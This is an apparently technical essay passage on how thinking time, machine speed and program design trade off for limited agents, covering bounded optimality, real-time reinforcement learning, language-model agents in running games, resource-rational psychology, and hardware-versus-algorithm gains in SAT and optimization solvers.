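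The performance profile of an algorithm is the curve of its answer quality against its running time. If an algorithm gives no answer until it finishes, its profile stays at zero and then jumps. With an anytime algorithm whose profile is smooth and flattens out, an agent should keep thinking until the improvement from another second is worth less than what is lost by waiting. Horvitz and colleagues built a program called Protos on this principle. Protos estimates how much longer to work on a problem before acting or turning to another one, and *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* describes its use for high-stakes medical decisions.

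The harm from delay does not always grow at a steady rate. An essay on Edge gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, where a decision that takes more than a few seconds is useless. With a deadline like this, an agent whose answers keep improving should think until the last safe moment. Faster hardware would improve its answer without making it act sooner.

### Two profiles on a faster machine

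How a faster machine changes thinking time depends on the shape of the performance profile, as two invented profiles show. In both, t is the thinking time in seconds, k is the speed-up factor, and delay costs c = 0.1 per second.

In the first, quality levels off at a maximum of 1:

quality = 1 − e^(−kt)

Suppose an agent's error after t seconds of thinking is e^(−kt), and each second of delay adds a loss of c. The agent should stop when the improvement per second, k·e^(−kt), has fallen to c, which happens at t = ln(k/c)/k. The total loss compared with a perfect, instant answer is the remaining error plus the loss from the delay.

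In the second, quality grows with the logarithm of the amount of computation:

quality = 0.2 ln(1 + kt)

Here the best thinking time is 2 − 1/k seconds.

| Speed-up k | Levelling-off profile: best time | Levelling-off profile: total loss | Logarithmic profile: best time | Logarithmic profile: cost of the delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.30 s | 0.33 | 1 s | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.46 s | 0.056 | 1.9 s | 0.19 |
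| 100 | 0.07 s | 0.008 | 1.99 s | 0.199 |

With the levelling-off profile, the agent on the faster machine does more computation but finishes much sooner, and the loss almost disappears. With the logarithmic profile, the agent thinks for longer on a faster machine because it gains more from each second. Its answers are much better, but the penalty for delay almost doubles.

To cover other profiles, let n = kt be the amount of computation and Q(n) the quality it produces. The agent maximises Q(n) − cn/k, so it stops when Q′(n) = c/k. The cost of the delay, cn/k, then equals n × Q′(n). Speed removes this cost only if n × Q′(n) shrinks towards zero as n grows. It does for the levelling-off profile, but for the logarithmic one it approaches 0.2. If quality grew with the square root of computation, the cost would increase without limit, and doubling the machine's speed would double the best thinking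 time.

Profiles like these can't rise forever if utility has a maximum. If the best possible decision is worth 2, the agent with the logarithmic profile reaches that maximum at a speed-up of about 11,000. Beyond that point, extra speed only saves time, and at a speed-up of 100,000 the agent needs 0.22 seconds. The same is true of any profile with steadily diminishing returns and a maximum, so a large enough speed-up always removes the loss from delay.

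The returns to faster hardware may level off very slowly. Each further step in the office robot's search quadruples the computation, so if every step improved the decision by the same amount, decision quality would grow with the logarithm of computation time. More plausibly, later steps help less. Suppose each additional step reduces the remaining error by 10%. At a thousand routes per second, the robot should think for 0.48 seconds, and its total loss is 0.67. At a million routes per second, it should think for 0.29 seconds, and its total loss is 0.41. The thousandfold speed-up therefore removes less than half of the loss. Most of the remaining loss comes from how few steps ahead the robot searches, rather than from the delay.

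### Rivals with faster machines

The discussion so far has assumed that improving the agent's machine doesn't change how harmful a given delay is. That is reasonable when delay matters because the coffee is getting cold, but not when it matters because someone else may act first.

Suppose two chess programs play a timed game, and both machines double in speed. Each program can search about 0.2 half-moves further in the same time, or 0.4 with ideal pruning. Both play slightly better, but neither gains a speed advantage, and they can't both benefit because one player's win is the other's loss.

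The levelling-off profile can represent a race, such as two robots heading for the same lift. We assume that a rival who is twice as fast doubles the loss from each second of delay.

| Whose machine doubles in speed | Best thinking time | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 2.30 s | 0.33 |
| The agent's | 1.50 s | 0.20 |
| The rival's | 1.61 s | 0.52 |
| Both | 1.15 s | 0.33 |

When both machines double in speed, each side thinks for half as long and loses as much as before. The loss stays the same for any equal speed-up, and for the logarithmic profile too, because it depends only on the ratio of c to k.

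When only one side speeds up, it gains at the other's expense. If the rival's machine becomes ten times faster, c rises to 1, and the slower agent does best to act at once on its first guess, even though its own program and machine haven't changed.

Each side therefore has a reason to buy a faster machine, even if both would be better off without one. Suppose that doubling the speed costs 0.05. Including that price, buying reduces an agent's loss from 0.33 to 0.25 if its rival does not buy, and from 0.52 to 0.38 if its rival does. So both buy, and both lose 0.38 instead of 0.33. In a race of this kind, faster hardware does not remove the loss from thinking, and it adds the price of the machines.

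### Acting while thinking

An agent can keep acting while it plans. Studies of agents that learn by trial and error usually pause the environment while the agent chooses an action. In *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Ramstedt and Pal (2019) instead gave the agent exactly one time step to choose, while its previous action continued.

Ramstedt and Pal proved that an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) can represent an environment that keeps changing while the agent computes, if each state also includes the action already under way. The standard mathematics can therefore handle a fixed computing delay. Including the delay in the design still affects performance. Soft Actor-Critic, a leading algorithm of the time, did worse in real time than when the environment paused for its computation. Ramstedt and Pal's version, which used the known effect of the delay, did better.

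Larger networks may need many time steps to choose one action. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, divided the reward that an agent loses in real time into three parts:

total loss = loss from learning + loss from inaction + loss from delay

A video game might show 60 frames a second while a network takes ten frames to choose an action. If the network makes one choice at a time, it acts in only one frame out of ten, which causes the loss from inaction. Ten copies of the network, each starting one frame after the last, can act in every frame. But each action still responds to a screen ten frames old, which causes the loss from delay.

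In the worst case, the loss from delay per decision is at least proportional to 1 − pⁿ, where n is the number of frames that pass while the agent chooses and p is the probability of the most likely next state in the game's least predictable situation. If p is 1, the game is fully predictable, so delay does no harm. With ten frames of delay, 1 − pⁿ is about 0.10 if p is 0.99 and 0.65 if p is 0.9. More processors can keep the agent from being idle while it chooses, but only a faster choice or a more predictable game reduces the loss from delay.

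The experiments supported this analysis. In Tetris, networks with a million or more parameters (adjustable numbers) did no better than random play when they made one choice at a time. Staggered copies did far better, even with networks about a thousand times larger. The Atari game Krull is predictable enough that the agents beat human scores despite long delays. In Boxing, the opponent moves very unpredictably, and the large networks struggled to stay at human level. Such unpredictability is another reason delay hurts an agent facing a rival, since an opponent is harder to anticipate than a falling block. Riemer and colleagues gave every copy its own processor core, so their method needs a great deal of extra computation to keep the agent responsive.

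### Language models against a running clock

Language models that reason in words before acting can take many seconds to choose one action. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on three games: crossing a busy road, playing Snake and cooking with a partner. Each game advanced each time the model had generated a set number of tokens, so the results did not depend on hardware speed. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

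An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per game step, but only 0.05 with 4,000. Its plans were often out of date by the time it carried them out. An agent that always answered within one step handled the time limit, but its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones. Wen and colleagues then ran both kinds of reasoning together. One model planned without interruption, while another read the unfinished plan and chose an action before each step ended. The combined agent's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as the time per step shrank, and from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games became harder, but it used more computation than either agent alone.

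Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, built 100 small visual games, such as typing a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving, and ran each one at normal speed, slowed down, or paused while the model thought. Slowing a game by a factor of 64 lets the model do as much thinking per event as a machine 64 times faster would. The table shows the percentage of games that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved at the highest and lowest reasoning-effort settings tested.

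| Speed of the game | High effort | Low effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 9% | 8% |
| 4 times slower | 17% | not reported |
| 16 times slower | 48% | not reported |
| 64 times slower | 57% | 42% |
| Paused | 75% | 58% |

Speed was the main obstacle for this model. Extra reasoning barely helped at normal speed but added 15 percentage points when the game ran 64 times slower, which agrees with the theory that a faster machine makes more thinking worthwhile. The gains from slowing the game match neither of the invented profiles, because the first fourfold slowdown added 8 points, the second 31 and the third 9. Even at 64 times slower, the model scored 18 points lower than when the game was paused.

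Other copies of GPT-6 Astra built the games under instructions to rule out any way of avoiding action in real time, so the games don't represent ordinary work. They are still playable at normal speed, since one of the researchers solved 9 of 20 on seeing them for the first time.

GPT-6 Astra also did better without faster hardware when Aggarwal and Welleck let it write and run code. The model did its slow thinking while writing scripts, which then found the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. Its success rate at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%.

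*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li et al., 2026) compared a slow model with a fast one on six types of game, including Mario and Tetris. The slow model, GPT-6.1-sol, took about 19 seconds per response, and the fast one, Jev, took about half a second. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Speed alone was not enough for a high score, since another model that answered in 0.41 seconds scored only 1.65.

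Pan and colleagues also ran the games at 1.5 and 2 times their normal speed without speeding up the models. This puts the agent in the position of a chess player whose opponent alone gets a faster computer. Scores generally fell, but not in every game. One exception may be a game in which the agent schedules a bird's wing flaps in advance, so a late response does less harm.

The remedy was to run the slow model between games instead of during them. It analyzed Jev's failures, tested corrections in paused games, and wrote instructions for Jev to follow. After two rounds, Jev's average score rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with no help from the slow model during play. Computing in advance avoids the harm from delay here, as it does for a robot with a learned policy, but the score is still low.

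Models can also learn how much to think. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on Snake and on Frogger, a game about crossing traffic. One version trained on games that paused while it reasoned. When the time between game updates shrank from 400 tokens to 50, it lost at least 97% of its reward. Another version trained on games that kept running while it reasoned and gradually sped up over training, and it received each game update as it reasoned. It lost 18% of its reward on the types of task it had trained on and 31% on a new type.

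It also did better than a version trained to act without reasoning, so some thinking was worthwhile even at 50 tokens per update. In Snake at that speed, on familiar kinds of task, the model trained in an environment that waited for it to act earned a reward of 0.02. The same network earned 0.85 after the new training, with no extra time to think.

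## The best program for a given machine

Training raised the score of the Snake-playing network in the last section from 0.02 to 0.85 on the same hardware by making it a program better suited to acting under time pressure. Bounded optimality makes this the general aim, which is to find the best program for a given machine. Perfect rationality requires the best action, and type II rationality requires the best deliberation before each action, but a designer directly chooses only the program.

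### From actions to programs

Russell and Subramanian define bounded optimality using these terms:

- An agent function f gives an action for every possible history of percepts (the things the agent has sensed). Doing nothing while still thinking counts as an action, so f records when the agent acts as well as what it does.
- A machine M runs a program l one time step at a time. It can carry out only so many instructions per step, so in many steps the program has no decision ready and the agent does nothing new.
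- E is a class of environments, with a probability p(e) for each environment e in it.
- U is the utility of everything that then happens in the environment.

A program and a machine together determine an agent function. Their value is the average utility that results:

V(l, M, E) = Σ_{e ∈ E} p(e) · U(what happens when l runs on M in e)

A perfectly rational agent has the agent function with the highest value of all, whether or not any machine could produce it. A bounded-optimal agent has the program

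l_opt = argmax_{l ∈ L_M} V(l, M, E)

where L_M is the set of programs that M can run.

A chess program that needs millions of years for each move would lose a tournament game on time, because its agent function consists almost entirely of doing nothing. The best chess moves are computable, since some program eventually finds them. But no program on an ordinary computer can make those moves within the time limit, so an agent function that does so is not feasible on that machine.

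A bounded optimal program always exists for a machine with finite memory, because the machine can hold only finitely many programs and at least one of them must do as well as any other. Russell and Subramanian's example is a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory, which can hold 2^(2^26) different programs, a finite number with about 20 million digits.

Optimizing over programs can also change what a theory predicts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. If unlimited reasoners play a known number of rounds, the only equilibrium is betrayal in every round. Abraham Neyman's 1985 theorem, which Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis later proved, covers players that are simple machines with limited memory. An almost fully cooperative equilibrium exists for these players unless their number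 of internal states grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

### Three rules and an unknown deadline

Russell and Subramanian's smallest example has three decision rules. Rule r1 takes 2 seconds and recommends an action worth 0.2 on average, r2 takes 5 seconds and recommends one worth 0.5, and r3 takes 7 seconds and recommends one worth 0.7. A program is a list of rules to run in order. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. When it arrives, the machine takes the action recommended by the best rule it has finished, or gets a value of 0 if it has finished none.

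Running r3 alone scores 0.7 only if the deadline comes after 7 seconds, so its expected score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running r1 and then r2 scores 0.2 if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds and 0.5 if it falls later, so its expected score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| Program | Half the speed of M | M | Twice the speed of M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r1 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| r2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
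| r3 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| r1, r2 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| r1, r3 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| r2, r3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.455 |
| r1, r2, r3 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.435 |

Russell and Subramanian calculate the 0.25 for all three rules on M and give r1, r2 as an optimal program for it. The half-speed and double-speed columns are not in their paper, but they follow from the same formula.

Faster hardware changes which program is best. An owner who doubles the machine's speed and keeps running r1, r2 goes from 0.25 to 0.375. Switching to r3 as well brings the score to 0.455. The switch would have been a mistake on the old machine, and it becomes worthwhile once the new one is more than 1.2 times as fast. The program r2, r3 is among the best both on M and at double speed, but at half speed it earns nothing, and no program in the table is best at all three speeds. (There are so many ties because each rule's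 quality is exactly proportional to its running time.)

As the machine gets faster, the score of every program that includes r3 approaches 0.7, but the program r1, r2 never scores more than 0.5.

### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian applied the same method to a simulated mail sorter, which reads the postcode on each letter and drops it into a bin. The sorter has to deal with each letter before the next one arrives, and letters arrive at irregular intervals. A real system from 1992 used a single neural network on a chip. The simulated sorter could instead run several networks in turn, starting with a fast, rough one and moving on to slower, more accurate ones.

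It had 40 networks to choose from, with running times from 1 to 40 units. A network that ran for t units read the postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% after one unit and 93% after three. If no network had finished when the next letter arrived, the current letter went into a reject bin.

The best sequence of networks and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence did about 7% better with no additional computing resources. At slower rates, its advantage came from rejecting fewer letters, because a fast network had usually produced an answer even when the next letter came early. When the intervals between letters varied more around the same average, the sequence did about as well as before, and its lead over the best single network grew. Because the accuracy curve was assumed, the 7% is the gain from better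 ordering in a model, not an estimate of what a sorting office would have saved.

Running a sequence of rules helps only when the deadline is uncertain. If the machine knows the deadline, it should run the single best rule that finishes in time. If every second of delay lowers the value of the result by the same amount, it should run the rule with the highest quality after subtracting the loss from its running time.

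Finding the best sequence took little computation. The optimal program can always run its networks in order of quality, which leaves 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, sequences to consider. Russell and Subramanian's algorithm builds the best one from shorter ones in on the order of n²L steps, where n is the number of networks and L is their total running time. For the mail sorter, n²L is about 1.3 million.

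### Deciding how to decide

In 1967, the statistician Leonard Savage raised a problem with expected utility theory. To follow the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π must compute the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, or whether that would "entail paradox".

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, explains where a paradox might come from. Suppose you can take $100 or a second prize, which is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. You know how the second prize is defined, but not what it is worth. You could guess, or test the number on a computer. If the test is expensive, you have to decide whether to run it, and you may not know how long it will take. You could buy a book on algorithms to find out, but first you have to decide whether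 it is worth buying. An economist who assumes that people choose actions imperfectly, because choosing well takes time and effort, seems to have no grounds for assuming that they choose their methods perfectly.

Lipman's answer is to keep enlarging the list of options. He starts with the two prizes, then adds every method for choosing between them, then every method for choosing a method, and so on. He proved that this process eventually reaches a list that already contains every way of thinking further about the options on it, although it may have to continue beyond all the finite levels. The economist goes through the levels, while the agent just takes whichever option on the final list looks best. Thorstad (2022) objects in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* that such a problem hardly resembles anything a limited agent faces, because each level is much harder to think about than the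 one below and the benefit of going up another level soon becomes small.

Bounded optimality prevents the regress from starting, because the agent never has to decide which program to run. It is already running one, and whatever it does to choose among its own methods is part of that program. This choosing runs on M and takes time, so V already counts it. For example, a program that spends three seconds choosing among the three rules and then runs r2 would finish after eight seconds and score 0.10, while a program that runs r2 at once would score 0.25.

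Someone still has to pick the program, and designers are limited too. This hardly matters for the mail sorter, since the designer does the 1.3 million steps once and the sorter uses the result on every letter. But a person who faces a single unfamiliar decision has no designer. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that for one decision in one situation, bounded optimality amounts to type II rationality, which raised the original difficulty. Their approach defines what it means for a limited agent to be as good as possible, but it leaves the designer to find that agent, which saves work only when the agent will face many similar decisions.

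The approach also does not settle how to judge individual actions. Thorstad imagines someone booking a hotel for a conference who takes the first room that costs under $150, is within five miles and meets a few other conditions. This person may reject an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away and then book a barely acceptable one at nearly $150. Searching this way may be sensible, but the booking looks irrational. Simon and most of his followers call the booking rational because it came from an appropriate procedure.

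Thorstad thinks this erases a distinction we need. When told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people quickly answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. It may be reasonable to rely on quick methods for such questions, but that does not make the reasoning behind the ten-cent answer any better.

Russell has since taken the more radical view that no notion of rational action makes sense for a limited system, because it would have to specify what the system should do when the system cannot calculate what to do. He thinks we can ask only which configuration does best on average. We then don't have to defend the hotel booking as rational, but we also can't judge whether a particular action was rational, which people do all the time. This loss may be smaller than it seems, because the utility function can still rank the two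 rooms, so an observer can call the booking a mistake without saying that the guest should have searched differently.

### Asymptotic bounded optimality

Exact bounded optimality is fragile because a slightly faster machine may have a different best program. Complexity theorists avoid a similar problem by ignoring constant factors. They count sorting n items in about n log n steps instead of n² as progress, but not making each step twice as fast. Russell and Subramanian introduced asymptotic bounded optimality (ABO) so that theories of limited agents could ignore constant factors too.

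A program l is ABO on M if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every rival program l′ and every n greater than n₀,

V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E)

- n measures the complexity of the environment, such as the number of parcels to deliver.
- kM is the machine M made k times faster, or given k times as much memory.
- V* is the program's lowest value in any environment in E of complexity n.

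This means the program would match any rival if its own machine were faster by some constant factor. A second version of the definition uses average values instead of the lowest values. Under it, r3 is ABO in the three-rule example, because on a machine about 1.09 times as fast as M it scores 0.25, the highest score of any program on M. Rule r1 alone is not ABO, because it scores at most 0.2 on any machine.

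The definition makes the machine k times faster instead of giving the program k times as long. For an ordinary algorithm that runs until it finishes, the two are equivalent. But an agent's program may set its own stopping time by weighing a better answer against the delay. A robot that plans for only one second because the coffee is getting cold gains nothing from being allowed ten. Another way to describe a faster machine is to slow down the whole world by a factor of k, as Aggarwal and Welleck did with their games, but Russell and Subramanian consider this less realistic.

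Asymptotic bounded optimality (ABO) distinguishes slowness that faster hardware can fix from slowness that only a better program can fix. Suppose the best program for planning the delivery of n parcels takes n³ steps. A planner that takes 5n³ steps can match it for any number of parcels by running on a machine five times faster. If the planner instead takes 2^n steps, a thousandfold speed-up lets it keep up only as far as 23 parcels, and a millionfold speed-up only as far as 35. No fixed speed-up is enough for every n, so this planner is not ABO. Russell and Subramanian also proved that when only a correct answer counts, and sooner is better, the ABO programs are exactly those that complexity theorists call optimal.

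This standard excludes some useful work, such as the mail sorter's 7% gain, because a single network on a somewhat faster chip would do as well as the best sequence of networks. Leaving such gains to engineers seems acceptable, provided that the constants involved are reasonable.

### One program for every deadline

A designer may not know how urgent the agent's decisions will be. Russell and Subramanian showed how to build a universal program, which is ABO for a family of deadlines and delay costs. It runs a series of programs, each designed for a fixed deadline twice as long as the one before. In the three-rule example, the deadlines are 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. No rule finishes within 1 second, r1 is best for 2 and 4 seconds, and r3 is best for 8, so the universal program runs r1, r1 again, and then r3.

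A program that runs a series of programs in turn, each designed for a deadline twice as long as the last, needs a machine about four times faster to match a program designed for the actual deadline. Suppose a specialized program has an answer ready after 5 seconds. The next deadline in the series is 8 seconds, and the program designed for it gives an answer at least as good. Running the series through that program takes at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, or 3.75 seconds on a machine four times faster. In general, the next deadline is less than twice the time needed, and running all the programs up to it takes less than twice that deadline, so the total is less than four times the time needed. If the programs in the series need a faster machine to match others designed for the same deadlines, the total speedup required is four times that factor.

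On the original machine, the universal program scores 0.16 in the three-rule example, well below the best possible 0.25. On a machine four times faster, it scores 0.55, where the best program scores 0.58. This extra speed is a small requirement for a program that doesn't have to know the deadline. For the office robot, which has four options at each step, a fourfold speedup adds exactly one move of planning depth.

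The universal program also needs a rule for when to stop. If an event marks the deadline, such as the arrival of the next letter, the program stops then. If its answer instead loses value steadily with delay, the designer must supply a level of quality at which to stop. This is Simon's satisficing rule, used here in a program with a proven guarantee.

### Hutter's fastest algorithm

Russell and Subramanian wrote that they would be happy with an ABO program for any interesting task unless k were enormous. An algorithm by Marcus Hutter shows that this condition is too weak.

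Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, starts from any program that solves a problem, however slowly, and does three things at once:

- It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for ones which establish that some other program always gives the same answers within a stated time limit.
- It spends another 10% working out what those time limits are for the input at hand.
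- It spends the remaining 80% running whichever program currently has the lowest limit.

For an input x, its running time is at most

5 · t(x) + d · (time to compute t(x)) + c

where t(x) is the proven time limit of any program that provably solves the problem, including the fastest. The numbers d and c depend on that program but not on x. Nobody needs to know the program in advance. For example, if someone could prove that a new method multiplies n × n tables in about n² log n steps, Hutter's algorithm would already be within a factor of about five of it for large enough tables.

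The problem is c, which grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Hutter's bound for it, omitting a further constant, is about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L² steps for a proof of L bits. A proof of 1,000 bits is only about 125 characters long, far too short to establish anything interesting about a program, but the bound is already about 10^309 steps. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would need about 10^258 seconds to run them. If the fastest program takes n³ steps, c is larger than n³ until n reaches about 10^103. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and offers the result partly as a warning against ignoring constants.

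For a problem whose fastest program has a proof and an easily computed time limit, Hutter's algorithm satisfies the definition of ABO, at least against rivals that also have proofs. The factor k is only slightly more than five, so it passes Russell and Subramanian's test, but n₀, the size above which the guarantee begins, is enormous. An engineer therefore learns very little from a claim that a program is ABO without values for both numbers. When both are small, faster hardware can make up the difference. In Hutter's case, almost all the difficulty lies in the constant left to the engineers, and faster hardware helps as little as it did with AIXItl.

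### Finding the program and choosing the environments

The number of possible programs has 20 million digits, so nobody can search them all. Russell and Subramanian joke that they are "not yet ready to announce" the best chess program for their eight-megabyte computer. This raises the question of whether bounded optimality has replaced one unreachable ideal with another.

No program on the machine can be perfectly rational, but some program is bounded-optimal, even if nobody ever identifies it. In restricted cases, designers can get close to its performance. Russell and Subramanian proved that a system that learns its rules from experience loses little when its errors are small. If each learned rule is within 0.01 of the best rule with the same running time, and the system's estimates of the rules' quality are also within 0.01, the resulting program scores at most 0.03 less than the best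 one. The proofs cover only programs that run a list of rules, which are far from general planners. Russell and Subramanian leave open the case of an agent that keeps learning throughout its life, which may have no settled best program.

Perhaps a more serious weakness is that the best program depends on the choice of environments. If the deadline in the three-rule example always fell after 3 seconds, r1 would be best, and if it always fell after 8 seconds, r3 would be. If E contained a single predictable environment, the best program might be a fixed list of actions that does no planning. The universal program removes the dependence on time pressure, but it still assumes a fixed ranking of actions. A proof of bounded optimality is therefore only as good as the designer's description of where the agent will work. Perfect rationality also needs probabilities and utilities from somewhere, so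 this weakness is not unique to bounded optimality, but a program fitted closely to the wrong environments may do badly where the agent actually works.

Russell and Subramanian expected ABO designs to be stable over a reasonably wide range of machine speeds, except on machines so small that every change in speed alters the best design and machines powerful enough to compute the perfect decision. Bounded optimality adds nothing in the second case. Whether a planning agent could have such a powerful machine depends on how fast its problems grow.

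### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists have a machine that no engineer can replace with a faster one, the human brain. Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths adapted bounded optimality to study it, and call the result resource rationality. The best mental strategy h for a given brain and environment is

h* = argmax_h (expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental resources that h uses)

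Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, distinguishes this from Simon's bounded rationality. Simon excluded strategies that people lack the resources to carry out, but deliberately left open which of the others they should use. Under resource rationality, people should use the best of them, so the theory makes definite predictions.

To apply it, researchers describe the problem that some part of the mind solves, propose a set of strategies the brain could use and a cost for each, and calculate which strategy is best. They then compare that strategy's predictions with what people do, and revise their assumptions about the brain if the predictions don't match.

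Lieder's *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality* applies this method to the anchoring bias, in which people's estimates stay too close to a number they have just had in mind. In his model, a person starts from that number and adjusts the estimate step by step. After 250 adjustments the starting number no longer matters, but each adjustment takes time, so it is best to stop much earlier, while some bias remains. The model predicts more bias when the penalty for taking time is high and less when the penalty for errors is high, and two experiments confirmed both predictions.

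People also overestimate how often extreme events such as shark attacks occur. Griffiths explains this with Russian roulette. If one chamber in six holds a bullet, someone who imagines outcomes as often as they really happen needs 38 imagined rounds to be 99.9% sure of picturing the bullet at least once. A hurried thinker does better to imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how much it matters. If dying matters a thousand times as much as surviving the round, more than 99% of the imagined rounds include the bullet, so one is usually enough. But this strategy makes disasters seem more common than they are, and the thinker can only partly correct for that.

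Lieder and his colleagues also had a computer search for the best strategies in a gambling task. The highest payoff was 25 cents, and looking up each payoff cost the equivalent of one cent. In one version of the task, the best strategy it found was to check what each bet pays for the most likely outcome and accept the first that pays about 16 cents or more. This is satisficing, which Simon had proposed because optimizing was too hard, but here it is optimal once the cost of looking is included. In a later experiment, people often used this strategy when it was optimal. Across several versions of the task, people's decisions were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been.

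The method calls for caution because a researcher who can revise the assumptions about the brain until the model fits could make almost any behaviour look optimal. Russell remarks that showing people's mistakes to be well designed takes "enough assumptions". The anchoring experiments are better evidence than the general framework because the model predicted how the bias would change before anyone measured it.

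Griffiths argues that a machine with far more computing power than people have would also need a theory of how someone with limited time and a limited brain ought to act, in order to work out what people want from what they do. If it assumed that people were perfectly rational, it might conclude from their failure to cure cancer that they did not want a cure.

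## What happened to planning as machines became faster

Computers have become many millions of times faster since the 1950s, and programmers have improved planning programs over the same period. Modern programs plan better than early ones because of both changes, and a list of past achievements doesn't show how much each contributed. Some researchers have separated the two effects by running old programs on new machines and new programs on old ones.

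### Old and new SAT solvers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran such an experiment on SAT, the general form of the earlier 3SAT puzzle about satisfying a list of clauses. SAT is closely related to planning because a program can translate a question like "is there a plan of at most 20 steps?" into a SAT puzzle, with one variable for each possible action at each step. A SAT solver then does the search.

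A simple solver sets one variable at a time and backs up when a clause fails. Since the late 1990s, most solvers have also identified the few choices that caused the failure and added a clause forbidding that combination, which can rule out a large part of the remaining search. Newer solvers also simplify the problem beforehand, restart more often and discard added clauses that don't help.

Fichte and colleagues tested three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. They used an old computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor from 1999 and a new one with a 2.6 GHz Xeon from 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 puzzles. The table shows how many puzzles each solver solved.

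| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers averaged 94 puzzles on the old computer, and the old solvers averaged 80 on the new one. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had at least as much impact as better hardware.

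The combined gain from new hardware and new solvers is larger than the sum of their separate gains. The old solvers solved an average of 53 puzzles on the old computer. Replacing only the computer adds 27, replacing only the solvers adds 41, and replacing both adds 138. The new computer therefore adds 27 puzzles with the old solvers but 97 with the new ones. Part of this difference may come from the test set, whose compilers chose mostly puzzles of medium difficulty, so a solver that reaches the middle of the range gains many at once. Still, twenty years of faster hardware gained Grasp only three puzzles.

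The solvers' rankings also changed with the machine. Among the old solvers, grasp was the best and siege the worst on the 1999 computer, but siege was clearly the best on the 2019 computer. The order of the three new solvers reversed too, though their results on the 2019 computer were too close for this to mean much. Russell and Subramanian's theory leads us to expect such reversals, because the best program depends on the machine that runs it.

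The experiment did not test some strengths of the new hardware and the new solvers. Fichte and colleagues used no parallel solvers, so some of the new processor's cores went unused. They also left out the very large puzzles from recent competitions, which the old computer could not have handled.

### Two decades of mathematical programming

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) estimates how many times faster solvers have become, which a count of solved puzzles doesn't show. It covers programs that many companies use to plan production and deliveries. In linear programming, the planner chooses quantities that minimise a total cost while staying within limits, and every cost and limit is proportional to the quantities. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities must also be whole numbers, such as the number of vans to send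 out. This requirement makes the problem NP-hard.

| Average speed-up, 2001 to 2020 | Linear | Mixed-integer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From hardware | 20 | 20 |
| From algorithms | 9 | 50 |
| Total | 180 | 1,000 |

The speedups from hardware and algorithms multiply, so it is fair to credit each in proportion to its logarithm. By that measure, hardware accounts for 58% of the progress in linear programming and 43% in mixed-integer programming.

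These averages hide large differences between problems. Koch and colleagues add that the averages considerably understate the progress in algorithms. The old solvers could not solve many problems that now take seconds, and nobody can calculate a speed-up for a problem that the old solver never finished.

Other estimates for algorithms are far higher. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that commercial solvers doubled in speed every 13 months over 21 years on 1,892 mixed-integer problems, a factor of nearly 700,000 with the hardware held fixed. Perhaps the main reason for the difference is that the longer record includes earlier breakthroughs. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes a single new version that made commercial solvers almost ten times faster, mainly by adding cutting planes. A solver with cutting planes first ignores the whole-number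 requirement and might get an answer of 2.5 vans. It then adds a constraint that excludes this answer but no whole-number plan, and solves the problem again. Ralph Gomory had published the basic method in the 1950s, but it took decades for anyone to program it well enough to achieve this gain.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that in several fields of computer science, better algorithms have often had the same effect as doubling the available computation every one or two years. Hardware improved roughly as fast in the decades when the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years.

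### A modern chess program on a 1994 computer

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%, counting a draw as half a win.

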